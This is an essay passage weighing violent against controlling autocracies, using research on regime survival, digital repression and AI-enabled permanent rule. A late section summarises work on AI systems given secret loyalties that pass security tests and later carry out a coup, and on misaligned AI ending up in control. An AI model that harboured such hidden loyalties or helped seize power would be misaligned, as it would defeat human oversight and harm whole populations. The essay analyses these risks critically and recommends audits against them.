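A person can say honestly, and with full knowledge of the facts, that she is content, but be content only because she has stopped wanting what she can't have. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster thinks this change happens without the person noticing, and he distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to do without something one knows one can't have. Contentment that comes from the unnoticed change is a bad argument for continuing to deny people what they have stopped wanting.

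Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 percent of the widows did, though widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. Martha Nussbaum later described women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme came to the area, they hadn't been angry about their condition, because they knew no other. Both conclude that we should judge how people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be, such as whether they can read, move about or take part in politics, as well as by how they feel.

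By that standard, the subjects of a controlling regime lose a lot even if they are all cheerful. The conformity that D'Acunto and colleagues found also looks like what Elster describes, since people kept avoiding what the old regime disapproved of when nobody was watching any more. But some of them may have kept their old wishes and just stayed cautious, so someone who tells an interviewer that he isn't gay may have adapted or may be lying.

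The usual reply is that setting aside people's own verdicts on their lives is paternalistic. A philosopher who tells a satisfied East German that her satisfaction doesn't count claims to know her interests better than she does, as the regime did. Uma Narayan made a similar objection in a 2002 essay about Muslim women in Delhi who lived in seclusion. The women could describe exactly how seclusion limited their education and movement, but they also valued the status it gave them. Narayan thought that outsiders who called them dupes had missed that the women were bargaining under real constraints. The historian Mary Fulbrook, quoted by Lichter and colleagues, says much the same of East Germans in the 1960s and 1970s, who "felt they had to try to work with socialism".

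The reply has some support from people who had lived under both systems. In a 2009 Emnid poll, 57 percent of East Germans said that East Germany had had more good sides than bad. They could speak freely by then, so fear of the police can't explain the result. Nostalgia may explain part of it, and the sample left out the millions who had fled or moved west. But the poll is good evidence that many lives under control were worth living. People who remembered secure jobs and cheap childcare fondly may still have resented the informers, so the poll doesn't show that surveillance did them no harm.

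The charge of paternalism is strongest when someone wants to override a person's choices for her own good. Opening the border or closing the censor's office doesn't do that, since a woman who liked her quiet life can carry on with it, and her neighbour can now leave. We can also doubt whether her contentment measures her loss without telling her how to live. But if we discount reported contentment, we need another measure of loss, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out whether the right figure is 1 percent or 20 for people who sincerely say they have lost nothing.

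### Deaths without killing

So far the controlling regime has had the advantage of killing few people. An average of just over twenty people a year died trying to escape across East Germany's border. But a government that silences critics can also cause deaths without shooting anyone.

Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He thought this was because newspapers report starvation early, and ministers who ignore it risk losing the next election. He mainly contrasted India, which had no major famine after independence, with China, where most estimates of famine deaths between 1959 and 1961 range from about 15 to 45 million.

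The Chinese famine followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialize within a few years by forcing peasants into communes. In 1957 the party had punished hundreds of thousands of people for criticizing it, so few dared to report bad news. Local officials competed to announce record harvests, and the state based its share of the grain on these false reports. Sen says that at the height of the famine the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

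The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in 2015 that regions growing more food per person had higher death rates during the famine, but not in other years. The state had planned to take the most food from those regions and couldn't adjust when the harvest fell short. That fits Sen's account, though bad information wasn't the only cause. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued it. Mao's China also executed and beat to death a great many people, so it doesn't meet the definition of a controlling regime used here. But most of those who died in the famine starved, so a count of executions would leave them out.

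Critics have named possible exceptions to Sen's rule, such as Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, though whether they count depends largely on how many deaths make a famine substantial. A more serious qualification comes from Sen himself, who calculated with Jean Drèze in 1989 that nearly four million fewer Indians would have died each year if India had had China's ordinary death rates. About every eight years, that adds up to more deaths than they attributed to the Chinese famine. A free press is good at exposing a sudden disaster but may treat chronic hunger as normal, while a state that controls every village can also use that control to vaccinate the children there.

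Bollyky, Templin and colleagues (2019) studied 170 countries in *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality*. Excluding deaths from HIV, they found that adult life expectancy was on average 3 percent higher ten years after a country became a democracy than it would otherwise have been. The clearest benefits were for heart disease and other illnesses that need long-term care and attract little foreign aid. A country's experience of democracy explained about 22 percent of the change over time in its death rate from heart disease, more than national income did. When they left free and fair elections out of their measure of democracy, the link with non-communicable diseases disappeared.

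Such figures can't prove that democracy saves lives. Countries don't become democracies at random, and whatever brought down the old regime may also have improved the hospitals. Many poor countries don't register most deaths, so the researchers had to rely on modelled estimates. *Democracy Matters for Child Health*, a 2025 article, says most studies have linked democracy to better health, but a few have found little or no effect and attribute better health to national income instead.

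The two Germanys have better records. Kühn, Dudel and colleagues (2017) describe how a significant gap in mortality opened between East and West while Germany was divided, and how East German death rates fell towards the western level after reunification. Around 1990, life expectancy differed by about three years. If the regime caused even a tenth of that, it shortened the average East German life by almost four months, far more than the border guards' bullets did. But as with satisfaction, freedom arrived together with western money, medicines and hospital equipment, so we can't separate their effects in the German figures either.

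### Structural violence

In 1969 the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung proposed a way to count such deaths. He defined violence as whatever makes people's lives worse than they could have been. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis today is violence because medicine could have prevented it, which wasn't true in the eighteenth century. He called violence structural when it comes from the way a society works and no particular person carries it out. Galtung's example of personal violence was one husband beating his wife. His example of structural violence, a million husbands keeping a million wives in ignorance, describes a controlling regime quite well.

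Kenneth Boulding, an economist and peace researcher, objected to Galtung's definition of violence in 1977. He argued that poverty and violence have different causes and remedies, and that using one word for both makes each harder to understand. If every preventable death is violence, democracies are violent too, and so is every government that spends money on stadiums instead of clinics. The definition would also remove the distinction between a ruler who has people shot and one who runs a poor health service.

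When we ask which rulers commit the graver wrong, it makes sense to count only the deaths that they intended, foresaw or could easily have learned about. Romania's deaths from illegal abortions clearly count. In 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu banned most abortions, and the state later had doctors examine women at work to detect pregnancies. Almost 10,000 women had died after illegal abortions by 1989. Nobody wanted them dead, but the deaths followed directly from controlling people's bodies, and the health ministry recorded them year after year. Deaths in the Chinese famine also count, at least from 1959, when Mao ignored the warnings. The death of an East German from a heart attack because the hospital had old equipment probably doesn't.

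If we are judging regimes by their outcomes, intentions don't matter, and we should count every death under either regime that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The violent regime is also an autocracy, and one that can barely govern is unlikely to run good hospitals. Infant mortality in Amin's Uganda was many times higher than in East Germany. Deaths from causes other than killing may therefore make the violent regime look worse year by year.

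This changes once we count how long each regime lasts. Suppose that free government would follow whichever regime fell and would raise adult life expectancy by 3 percent in either country. That is about a year and a half for each person, or more than a million life-years annually in a country of 50 million, at least five times what the massacres take. The controlling regime would delay this gain 180 years longer than the violent one. Over those extra years, around 200 million life-years would be lost, compared with 4 million in all the violent regime's killings. This estimate is unreliable because it applies an average measured ten years after a transition to nearly two centuries. But even if it is twenty times too high, the controlling regime would cause the greater loss of life.

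## Whether either kind of regime can be ended

The invented controlling regime has a 0.5 percent chance of ending each year, and the violent one has a 5 percent chance. Much of the case against control depends on that tenfold gap, which so far is only an assumption. The historical record suggests a smaller gap and gives reason to doubt that freedom usually follows when a violent regime falls. AI might widen the gap again by making control permanent, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

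### How long autocracies have lasted

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It counts a regime as over when a different group takes control of choosing leaders and policies, so Iran has had two regimes since 1925, although it has never been a democracy. The median regime lasted 14 years. Regimes with a constant chance of about 5 percent of ending each year would have that median, so the invented violent regime is about as fragile as an ordinary autocracy.

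The data sort regimes by who holds power, not by how much they kill or control. Monarchies were among the most durable, with about 2 percent ending each year, compared with about 13 percent of military regimes. Military and personalist regimes had a median life of eight years. In a personalist regime, such as Amin's Uganda, one man controls policy and appointments. Dominant-party regimes, such as East Germany's, usually lasted much longer.

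This gives the assumption some support, since ruling parties have often supervised daily life closely and several of the worst killers were strongmen. But no type seems to have had a yearly chance of ending close to as low as 0.5 percent, which would mean a median lifespan of about 140 years. North Korea's regime, probably the most controlling in the world, dates from 1948.

Regimes that commit mass killings can also last for decades. In Indonesia, the army and its allies killed at least 500,000 people in 1965 and 1966, and General Suharto, who took power during the killings, ruled until 1998. The Assad family's government in Syria killed thousands of people in Hama in 1982 and far more after 2011, and it lasted until December 2024. Both regimes also had powerful secret police, so neither is a pure example of the violent kind, and they may have lasted because they combined killing with control.

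Assuming that a regime has the same chance of ending every year can also be misleading. According to Geddes and colleagues, the old regime survived in only five of the 16 countries that were Communist in 1988. Several of the other regimes had depended on Moscow and fell almost together.

Suppose the controlling regime has a 2 percent chance of ending each year, so that it lasts 50 years on average instead of 200. If freedom follows both regimes and a year under either is equally bad, control does more total harm once that year is about 0.26 percent worse than a free one, up from 0.04 percent with the original figures. That is still only about one day a year, so someone who simply adds up harms will probably reach the same ranking. The correction matters more to someone who thinks control is worse mainly because it lasts for centuries.

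### Does repression keep rulers in power?

If controlling regimes lasted longer, that wouldn't show that control was the reason. A rich or well-organized state may be able to maintain a large secret police and also have other reasons for lasting. The comparison can also understate the effect of repression, because rulers repress people most when their own power is in danger. Repression could then look useless even if it worked, because the regimes that used it most would already have been more likely to fall.

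In a 2013 article covering both violence and restrictions on civil liberties, Abel Escribà-Folch found that repression helps dictators stay in office. But he was studying the survival of rulers, not regimes. Geddes and colleagues estimate that the average dictator lasts about seven years before someone ousts him, half as long as the average regime, and that the dictatorship survives his fall about half the time. Repression that protects a ruler from his rivals may therefore make little difference to whether his country becomes free.

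### Freedom or another dictatorship

Fewer than half of the autocratic breakdowns between 1946 and 2010 led to democracy. This weakens the argument that permanence decides which kind of regime is worse, because that argument depends on people being able to build something better once a violent regime falls. Democracy followed less than one time in five when a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion forced the regime out, but nearly three times in four when the rulers lost an election or changed the rules themselves. Force ended more than 80 percent of the personalist regimes that fell and more than 60 percent of the dominant-party ones.

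Geddes and colleagues warn that these figures don't control for other causes. A country with bitter ethnic divisions, for example, might be more likely to have a violent transition and less likely to become a democracy afterwards. The data also record how many people died during a regime's collapse, not how many it killed while in power, so they don't show what usually follows regimes that kill on a large scale.

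What follows a violent regime varies a lot. After Amin fell in 1979, Uganda had a disputed election and a civil war, and Yoweri Museveni has ruled since 1986. The Vietnamese army drove out Pol Pot in 1979, and the party it installed still governs Cambodia. In Cuba, Castro overthrew Batista's violent regime and replaced it with a controlling one. But Argentina's junta and Suharto's government in Indonesia gave way to elected governments.

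Since the Cold War, democracy has become more likely to follow the breakdown of an authoritarian regime. Between 1990 and 2010, about two in three breakdowns of dominant-party regimes led to democracy, as did about half of those of personalist regimes. Suppose the invented violent regime has a 5 percent chance of falling each year, and an identical regime replaces it whenever democracy doesn't. If democracy follows half the time, it takes 40 years to arrive on average. If it follows one time in five, as after forced breakdowns, it takes an average of 100 years, and five massacres occur in that time.

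If a controlling regime has a 2 percent chance of ending each year, and two in three such endings lead to democracy, democracy would take 75 years on average to arrive. These figures come from different periods and kinds of regime, so we can't use them to tell which country would become free first. But they show that a country under a violent regime might not become free any sooner, even if the regime is short-lived.

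### What terror does to the survivors

A massacre can also make change less likely by killing the people who might have organized it. Indonesia's Communist Party had about three million members before the killings of 1965 and 1966, and it never recovered. Fear among the survivors may have a similar effect, but it is harder to measure.

Zhukov and Talibova (2018), in *Stalin's terror and the long-term political effects of mass repression*, looked for effects of Stalin's repression in Russian elections held half a century or more after his death. They located about 2.3 million people whom the Soviet secret police had arrested for political crimes. They divided the country into squares of 25 by 25 kilometres and compared the number of people sent to the camps from each square with turnout there in national elections from 2003 to 2012.

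The police may have arrested more people in places that already opposed Moscow, and such places might vote less today for other reasons. To account for this, Zhukov and Talibova used each place's distance from a railway. The police moved prisoners by train, so they could arrest more people near the lines, most of which were older than the Soviet state. If railways affected recent turnout only through these arrests, the difference in turnout between places near and far from the lines would show the effect of repression. They estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in repression reduced turnout in the 2012 presidential election by 8.5 percent of the local electorate. They found the same pattern in Ukrainian elections between 2004 and 2014.

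That is a big assumption, because railways change towns in many other ways. Zhukov and Talibova reply that railway towns are richer today and that richer places in Russia tend to vote more, which should hide the effect rather than create it. Fraud is another problem, because officials inflated turnout more in places that had suffered less repression. When Zhukov and Talibova left out places with signs of ballot stuffing, the estimated effect became smaller but didn't disappear.

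Staying home on election day may also not be a sign of submission. The heavily repressed places gave more support to Putin's opponents. *The long-term effects of voting for autocracy* reports that Russians who first voted between 1946 and 1966 are especially likely to vote. If the Soviet state taught people to vote out of duty, not voting could be a small act of refusal.

Zhukov and Talibova measured arrests, not massacres. They argue that repression deters people most when those people expect it and think they can avoid it by keeping quiet. A strong state that arrests individuals for what they say comes close to meeting these conditions, but a weak state that kills a whole village does not, because obedience wouldn't have saved anyone. If they are right, lasting withdrawal from politics is more typical of control than of massacre.

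Studies of Stalin's less selective violence suggest that such violence frightens people only for a time. *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (Rozenas and Zhukov, 2019) examines Ukrainian communities that suffered in the famine of 1932 to 1934, which killed more than three million people. These communities behaved more loyally towards Moscow while it could credibly threaten to punish them, and showed more opposition when it couldn't. In western Ukraine, where Stalin's security services deported more than 250,000 people, *The Political Legacy of Violence* finds that the communities hit hardest later opposed the parties they associated with the perpetrators. A violent regime that is secure while it looks strong may therefore have many enemies once it weakens.

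### Unarmed movements

Unarmed people have ended many autocracies. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or secede. In their 2011 book, they reported that 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

The success rate has since fallen. In a 2020 article, Chenoweth put it at under 34 percent for nonviolent campaigns since 2010 and about 8 percent for violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns had also become smaller. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s but 1.3 percent after 2010. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the success rate for the early 2020s might be as low as one in six, according to data from Chenoweth's group at Harvard.

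These rates are a poor guide to people's chances of ending a controlling regime. The data include only campaigns that at least 1,000 people joined, so a state that stops every movement before it reaches that size adds no failures to the count. Someone who wants to start a movement there must have a lower chance of success than the published rate suggests, though nobody knows how much lower.

Large-scale killing doesn't always stop a movement that has already formed. Rulers need people to carry out the killing, and if those people refuse, the regime can fall. The UN human rights office estimates that Bangladesh's security forces and their allies killed as many as 1,400 people in the summer of 2024. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina still had to flee the country, because the army would no longer fire on civilians to enforce her curfew. In Iran in January 2026, the security forces did keep firing,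 and the protests ended.

### Digital control in practice

Rulers have more reason to fear protests than they used to. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) reports that coups brought down about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, while protests brought down 16 percent. Between 2001 and 2017, coups accounted for about 9 percent and protests for 23 percent.

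Researchers combined six expert ratings of what governments do online, such as monitoring social media and shutting down the internet, into one index of digital repression. They then followed each dictatorship over time and found that the risk of protest fell when the government increased digital repression. Cambodia is their main example. After a disputed election in 2013, the government temporarily blocked Facebook and set up a unit to watch for criticism online. The country had 36 anti-government protests in 2014 and one in 2017. But the government also used force against protesters, so we can't tell from this case how much the online measures contributed to the decline.

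The evidence that digital repression helps regimes survive is weaker. The typical dictatorship ruled for around ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for nearly 25 years since then, according to an estimate by the same three researchers quoted in Democracy Digest. The increase coincided with the spread of the internet, but coups also became rarer, which could explain much of it. Frantz and colleagues tested the link directly and found that dictatorships with more digital repression lasted longer, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. They don't claim that the link is causal.

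A 2023 study of China by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman comes closer to isolating a cause. They matched records of local unrest with government contracts for facial-recognition software and found that local authorities bought more of it after unrest. People protest more on fine days, so the economists tested whether the software worked by comparing how much unrest rose in fine weather. It rose less in places that had already bought more of the software. This is good evidence that the technology suppresses local protests. But the study covers less than a decade in a state that already had a large police force, and it doesn't measure whether the Communist Party is now less likely to fall.

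Protest counts may also be misleading, because governments can use preventive repression to stop people from mobilizing at all. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) draws attention to this tactic, which the political scientists Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu modeled mathematically in 2021. In their model, better technology makes preventive repression more effective, so the government uses more of it and is more likely to succeed, and protests decline even as abuses increase.

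Digital control doesn't necessarily replace violence. Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships with more digital repression also used more torture and imprisonment. In *Repression in the Digital Age*, Gohdes uses evidence from Syria and Iran to argue that digital infrastructure helps security forces use violence.

Radio, an older technology, had a similar effect in the Soviet Union between 1920 and 1940. In *Transmitting Terror* (Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Voth, 2026), a one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength went with roughly 40 percent more arrests and a 20 percent rise in the share of those arrested who were executed. In late East Germany, by contrast, better information seems to have led to fewer political imprisonments. New tools of control may therefore reduce killing under some rulers and increase it under others.

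### Ruling without human helpers

All autocrats so far have depended on people who could turn against them. Regime insiders oust most authoritarian leaders, as Yoo and Moon (2025) point out in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could end this dependence. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues its founders' goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

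The institution would first have to preserve those goals. A written constitution leaves many questions open, and later generations can't ask the founders what they would have thought of a new invention. An AI system that had learned the founders' views in detail could answer such questions. The institution could store copies of the system in many places and use error-correcting codes, which repair damaged data, to keep them identical.

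The institution would then need helpers to keep carrying out its goals. Soldiers and officials have their own wishes, but engineers might design AI systems that pursue only the institution's goals. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Even a system that did this at first might change as it learned from experience, so the institution could refer important decisions to a restored copy of the original. It could also test its systems in simulated crises and let many copies vote.

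AI systems wouldn't grow old, so the institution could avoid the problem of succession, which Caplan considered the main weakness of totalitarian states. The effect of this alone is uncertain. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people didn't age.

Finally, the institution would have to survive disasters and rebellions. With copies in many places and power stations that don't need sunlight, it could outlast a volcanic eruption that darkened the sky for years. If its loyal AI systems greatly outnumbered the population, it could assign one to watch each person.

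Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has. At that price, watching each of the invented country's 50 million people around the clock would cost about $4.4 trillion a year, more than twice the output of South Korea, which has a similar population. But they add that the price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold every decade. If that continued for twenty years, the cost would fall to about $120 billion a year.

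The argument assumes that the institution has no serious military or economic rivals, so it applies to a world government or an alliance of most of the world's powers, not to a single country with strong neighbours. Finnveden and colleagues claim that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it. They consider the steps about preserving goals and surviving shocks solid, but they are less certain that AI systems would stay loyal. If the systems did not stay loyal, Finnveden and colleagues think AI systems with other goals would probably end up ruling, which would not help the autocrat or his subjects.

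They also think that a regime whose only helpers were loyal machines would have little reason to censor ideas, because people who believed them couldn't threaten it. It would mainly have to stop anyone from building dangerous weapons, setting up a rival power or escaping into space. A permanent regime might therefore interfere with people less than the Stasi did, even though it dominated them far more completely.

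### Rulers who misinform themselves

Autocrats often get bad advice, and some researchers think this will eventually weaken even the most repressive of them. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, give a mathematical model of how this happens. In it, a dictator loses power only by choosing a risky policy when the regime is vulnerable, and needs an adviser to find out when that is. A competent adviser can tell, so he also knows when he would gain by lying to the dictator and siding with the opposition. A less competent one can't be sure, so he stays loyal.

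In the model, repression makes a challenge less likely but defeat more dangerous. A new ruler has more reason to kill a predecessor known for repression, because the predecessor might return and repress again. A dictator with such a record therefore fears betrayal more and chooses advisers who are less competent but more loyal. Their advice is worse, so the dictator makes more mistakes. Egorov and Sonin see this pattern in Putin's invasion of Ukraine and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait, among other cases.

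The cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because Egorov and Sonin chose them for their disastrous results. The model applies to any ruler who represses the opposition, so it doesn't predict that controlling regimes will decay faster than violent ones. But it gives a reason to doubt that a controlling regime's yearly chance of ending would stay at 0.5 percent, since that chance might rise as the ruler's record of repression grew.

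An AI adviser might solve the dictator's problem, since a machine that could never join the opposition could be both competent and loyal. But the dictator would have to trust the engineers who built it. In a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace described another problem that a loyal machine wouldn't solve. AI learns from data about what people say and do, but people in an autocracy hide what they think. The system may then confirm the ruler's mistaken beliefs, and his decisions will produce more misleading data. Democracies make such mistakes too, but elections and a free press expose some of them.

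Eddie Yang, another political scientist, has argued that the same problem limits AI as a tool of repression. When people censor themselves, the state has fewer examples with which to train its software to recognize dissent.

These arguments are strongest where the state relies on what people say in public. A government that can read private messages or track who meets whom may learn a lot that people would never say openly. Rulers can also permit some criticism because it is useful to them. According to Frantz and colleagues, the Chinese authorities often leave complaints about local corruption online to monitor local officials.

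Even a terrible mistake may not bring down a regime. China's Communist Party is still in power more than sixty years after the famine it caused.

### Years of evidence and centuries of rule

The data on regime survival cover 65 years, and those on digital repression cover 17. Neither period is long enough to identify a very durable regime. A regime with a 5 percent chance of ending each year has about a 42 percent chance of lasting 17 years, and one with a 0.5 percent chance has a 92 percent chance. The survival of a heavily digitized autocracy since 2000 is therefore only weak evidence that its yearly chance of ending is as low as 0.5 percent. It would take far longer to distinguish a 0.5 percent chance from zero.

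A regime's yearly chance of ending could also change while it is in power. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rulers could first make their regime stable enough to last a few decades, then use that time to find ways to make it last for centuries. If a regime began with an ordinary 5 percent chance of ending each year, and this chance fell steadily, halving every twenty years, the regime would have nearly a one-in-four chance of never ending.

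If Egorov and Sonin are right, a regime's yearly chance of falling may instead rise over time. If that chance began at 0.5 percent and doubled every twenty years, the regime would have about a 50 percent chance of falling within fifty years.

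## Judging a stable autocracy that rules with AI

In this hypothetical, the invented controlling regime acquires AI systems that reliably do what its ruler tells them. They read people's messages, detect when someone starts organizing a protest, and freeze her bank account or bar her from her profession before the protest begins. Other machines do the work of soldiers, police and informers, so the ruler no longer needs them to obey him. The country still has 50 million people, and the state kills hardly any of them. No government like this exists, and nobody yet knows how to make AI systems that reliable.

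### Four verdicts

Someone who thinks killing is worse than control would judge this AI autocracy less bad than the violent regime, because nearly everyone survives it. A follower of Shklar might object even less, since freezing someone's bank account is hardly cruelty in her sense, though people could still live in fear of what the machines might do next. This verdict could be reversed if the regime eventually killed enough people, perhaps in a single massacre late in its history.

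People who think total control is worse would probably condemn the AI autocracy more strongly than East Germany. East Germany's leaders needed tens of thousands of officers to cooperate, which gave the officers a little power over the leaders. Nobody has any power over the ruler of the AI autocracy. In Pettit's view, a court that could switch the machines off would change that, but a ruler who treated people leniently would not.

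Tocqueville cared more about what despotism does to people's abilities, so his judgment would depend on how much the ruler actually interferes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such a ruler would have little reason to censor ideas. The ruler also wouldn't need Havel's greengrocer to display a slogan, or anyone to spy on their friends. If people could still argue, worship and run their own associations, Tocqueville would object much less than Pettit.

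On the view that permanence decides which regime is worse, a truly permanent AI autocracy is worse than either invented regime. Insiders oust most authoritarian leaders, but this ruler has none. The judgment therefore depends on the regime's yearly chance of ending. If that chance were 2 percent, the AI autocracy would be what Ord calls a dark age, and there would be no special reason to fear it.

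Someone who refuses to rank the controlling and violent regimes could still say that the AI autocracy is worse than a controlling regime with a human police force. If both had the same laws and punishments, people under the AI autocracy would lose the chance that the police might one day refuse an order. Their neighbours would no longer inform on them, but the state would learn at least as much from its machines. She would rank the AI autocracy against the violent regime only if some fact made the comparison much easier, such as the control lasting ten thousand years. If she refuses to rank them because she thinks wrongs to different people don't add up, even that fact wouldn't change her answer.

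### Would it stay mild?

A stable autocracy that rules with AI would probably kill few people. A ruler who learns of a march a week ahead can detain its three organizers for a night instead of shooting at thousands of people. Stalin had thousands of his own officers and officials shot, partly because he feared they would turn on him. A ruler who used machines that reliably obeyed him instead of officers would not have that fear.

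But these reasons show only that the ruler would seldom need to kill, not that anything would stop him if he wanted to. Anyone who wants to seize or hold power has long needed many other people to cooperate, and in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this safeguard. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and design weapons. The paper is mainly about how someone might take power, even in a democracy, but people who could refuse to join a coup could also refuse to carry out a massacre, so replacing them with AI could remove that check too.

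History suggests that this safeguard works only sometimes. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched although thousands of armed police and soldiers were standing by. Local officials had no clear order from Berlin and decided not to use force. In Beijing that May, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters. The government imprisoned him and sent his troops into the city under other officers. Those troops and other units killed at least several hundred people. In 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in the Polish village of Józefów told his roughly 500 men that those who didn't feel up to shooting the village's Jews could step out. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen did so at first, and the battalion killed some 1,500 people that day.

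However, soldiers can restrain a ruler without ever refusing an order, because he may not dare to give one if he isn't sure they will obey it. Obedient machines remove this restraint because the ruler knows they will carry out his orders.

An autocrat who rules with AI may have less to lose by killing people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour and thought, people lose influence over the economy and the state, even without a coup. Their votes and consumer choices count for less, and they lose the influence that comes from institutions needing their work. A ruler who massacres a region today loses its farmers and taxpayers, but he would lose very little if machines did nearly all the work.

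Two rulers might therefore each kill twenty people a year for different reasons. One would like to kill more, but his generals might disobey and his economy needs workers. The other could kill as many people as he liked but chooses not to. The second ruler may be the better man, but his subjects are less safe because their lives depend on his restraint and his successor's. A low death toll over ten years is weaker evidence of safety under him than under the ruler who needs his generals.

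AI systems could refuse some orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules that stop AI systems from helping with coups, and audits to detect secret loyalties. These measures could protect a democracy whose institutions still decide how companies train AI, but they would do little for people whose ruler already controls the training.

Calculating expected deaths can account for the risk of a later massacre. The hypothetical violent regime kills an average of 5,000 people a year. The AI autocracy would have about the same average if each year it had a 0.5 percent chance of killing a million people, or a 0.05 percent chance of killing ten million. Those probabilities may overstate the risk from a ruler who has no need to kill.

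If the violent regime gives way to freedom after twenty years, it kills about 100,000 people in total. An AI autocracy that lasted for centuries would match that in expected deaths if there were a one-in-ten chance that any of its rulers killed a million people. It is hard to be confident that the chance is lower. So even someone who cares only about killing has a serious reason to think the AI autocracy could be worse.

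### Accepting control to prevent mass death

People might accept lasting control if it were the only way to prevent a catastrophe that would kill billions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom begins his argument for pervasive surveillance by comparing inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear bombs would have been a black ball if anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery. They turned out to be much harder to make, which Bostrom regards as luck.

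1. Technological progress may at some point make it easy for one person or a small group to cause mass destruction.
2. In a large enough population, a few people would do it, even at great cost to themselves.
3. States can't currently watch people closely enough to stop all of them in time.
4. Narrower measures don't work in general. Others may rediscover a secret, the materials may be everywhere, and punishment doesn't deter someone who is willing to die.
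5. General protection against such technologies therefore requires surveillance thorough enough to catch anyone who starts to prepare an attack.
6. Building such a system takes years, but a new danger might give only days of warning, so it may have to exist beforehand.

Bostrom adds that every country would have to take part, since an attacker could work from any state that refused. He estimates that even if making people kinder halved the number who would destroy civilization, this risk might fall by only 5 or 10 percent, because for some technologies one such person would be enough.

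To show what intensive surveillance could look like, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around their neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and sends anything suspicious to human officers. Software and other people monitor those officers. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, covering everyone in the world would take less than 1 percent of world output.

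Bostrom doesn't claim that anyone should build this. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He concludes that the possibility gives us a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but that other considerations might outweigh that reason. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion.

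The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, makes a similar argument but starts from the value of the future. If humanity lasts another million years at about its present size, some 100 trillion people will live. Even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 million lives. He also assumes that technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper, and that people can use almost any technology for harm. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything, and Huemer thinks that at least one of eight billion people would do it.

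Huemer then rejects two solutions. He argues that we can't restrict only the dangerous technologies, because we may not recognize them all in advance, and that we can't rely on defences, because it is usually easier to destroy things than to protect them. He concludes that we would have to monitor everyone all the time, especially government officials. He doesn't like this conclusion, and he asked his readers to suggest a better alternative. Some proposed changing people through education or genetic engineering. He replied that evolution and culture already make suicide and murder rare, but not rare enough if each of eight billion people could kill everyone.

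### How large the danger would have to be

Life-years give a rough idea of when surveillance would be worth accepting to prevent mass death. Suppose it made every year 10 percent worse for eight billion people, a loss equivalent to 800 million life-years annually. Bostrom counts the death of 15 percent of the world's population as devastation. That would be 1.2 billion people, who would lose 48 billion life-years if each had 40 years left. If we simply add up life-years, surveillance would do more good than harm by removing an annual risk of such a disaster greater than about 1.7 percent.

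All of Huemer's 100 trillion future people would have to live under the surveillance if it was permanent, so their number makes the case for it less overwhelming than it seems. However many people the future holds, making every future life 10 percent worse would be worthwhile only if it removed a risk of early extinction greater than 10 percent. This is less of a problem for McMahan's argument for accepting a greater risk of Soviet domination, because he expected the domination to end.

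The danger may also be much smaller than Huemer thinks. Very few people want to kill everyone, and those who do may not be competent enough. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay in defence of rapid technological progress, argues that dangerous inventions also have antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could stop an engineered virus without total surveillance, and faster progress would bring them sooner. But once a vaccine is invented, it may still have to reach billions of people, while an attacker has to release a virus only once. Bostrom's argument also concerns the cases where no defence is ready in time.

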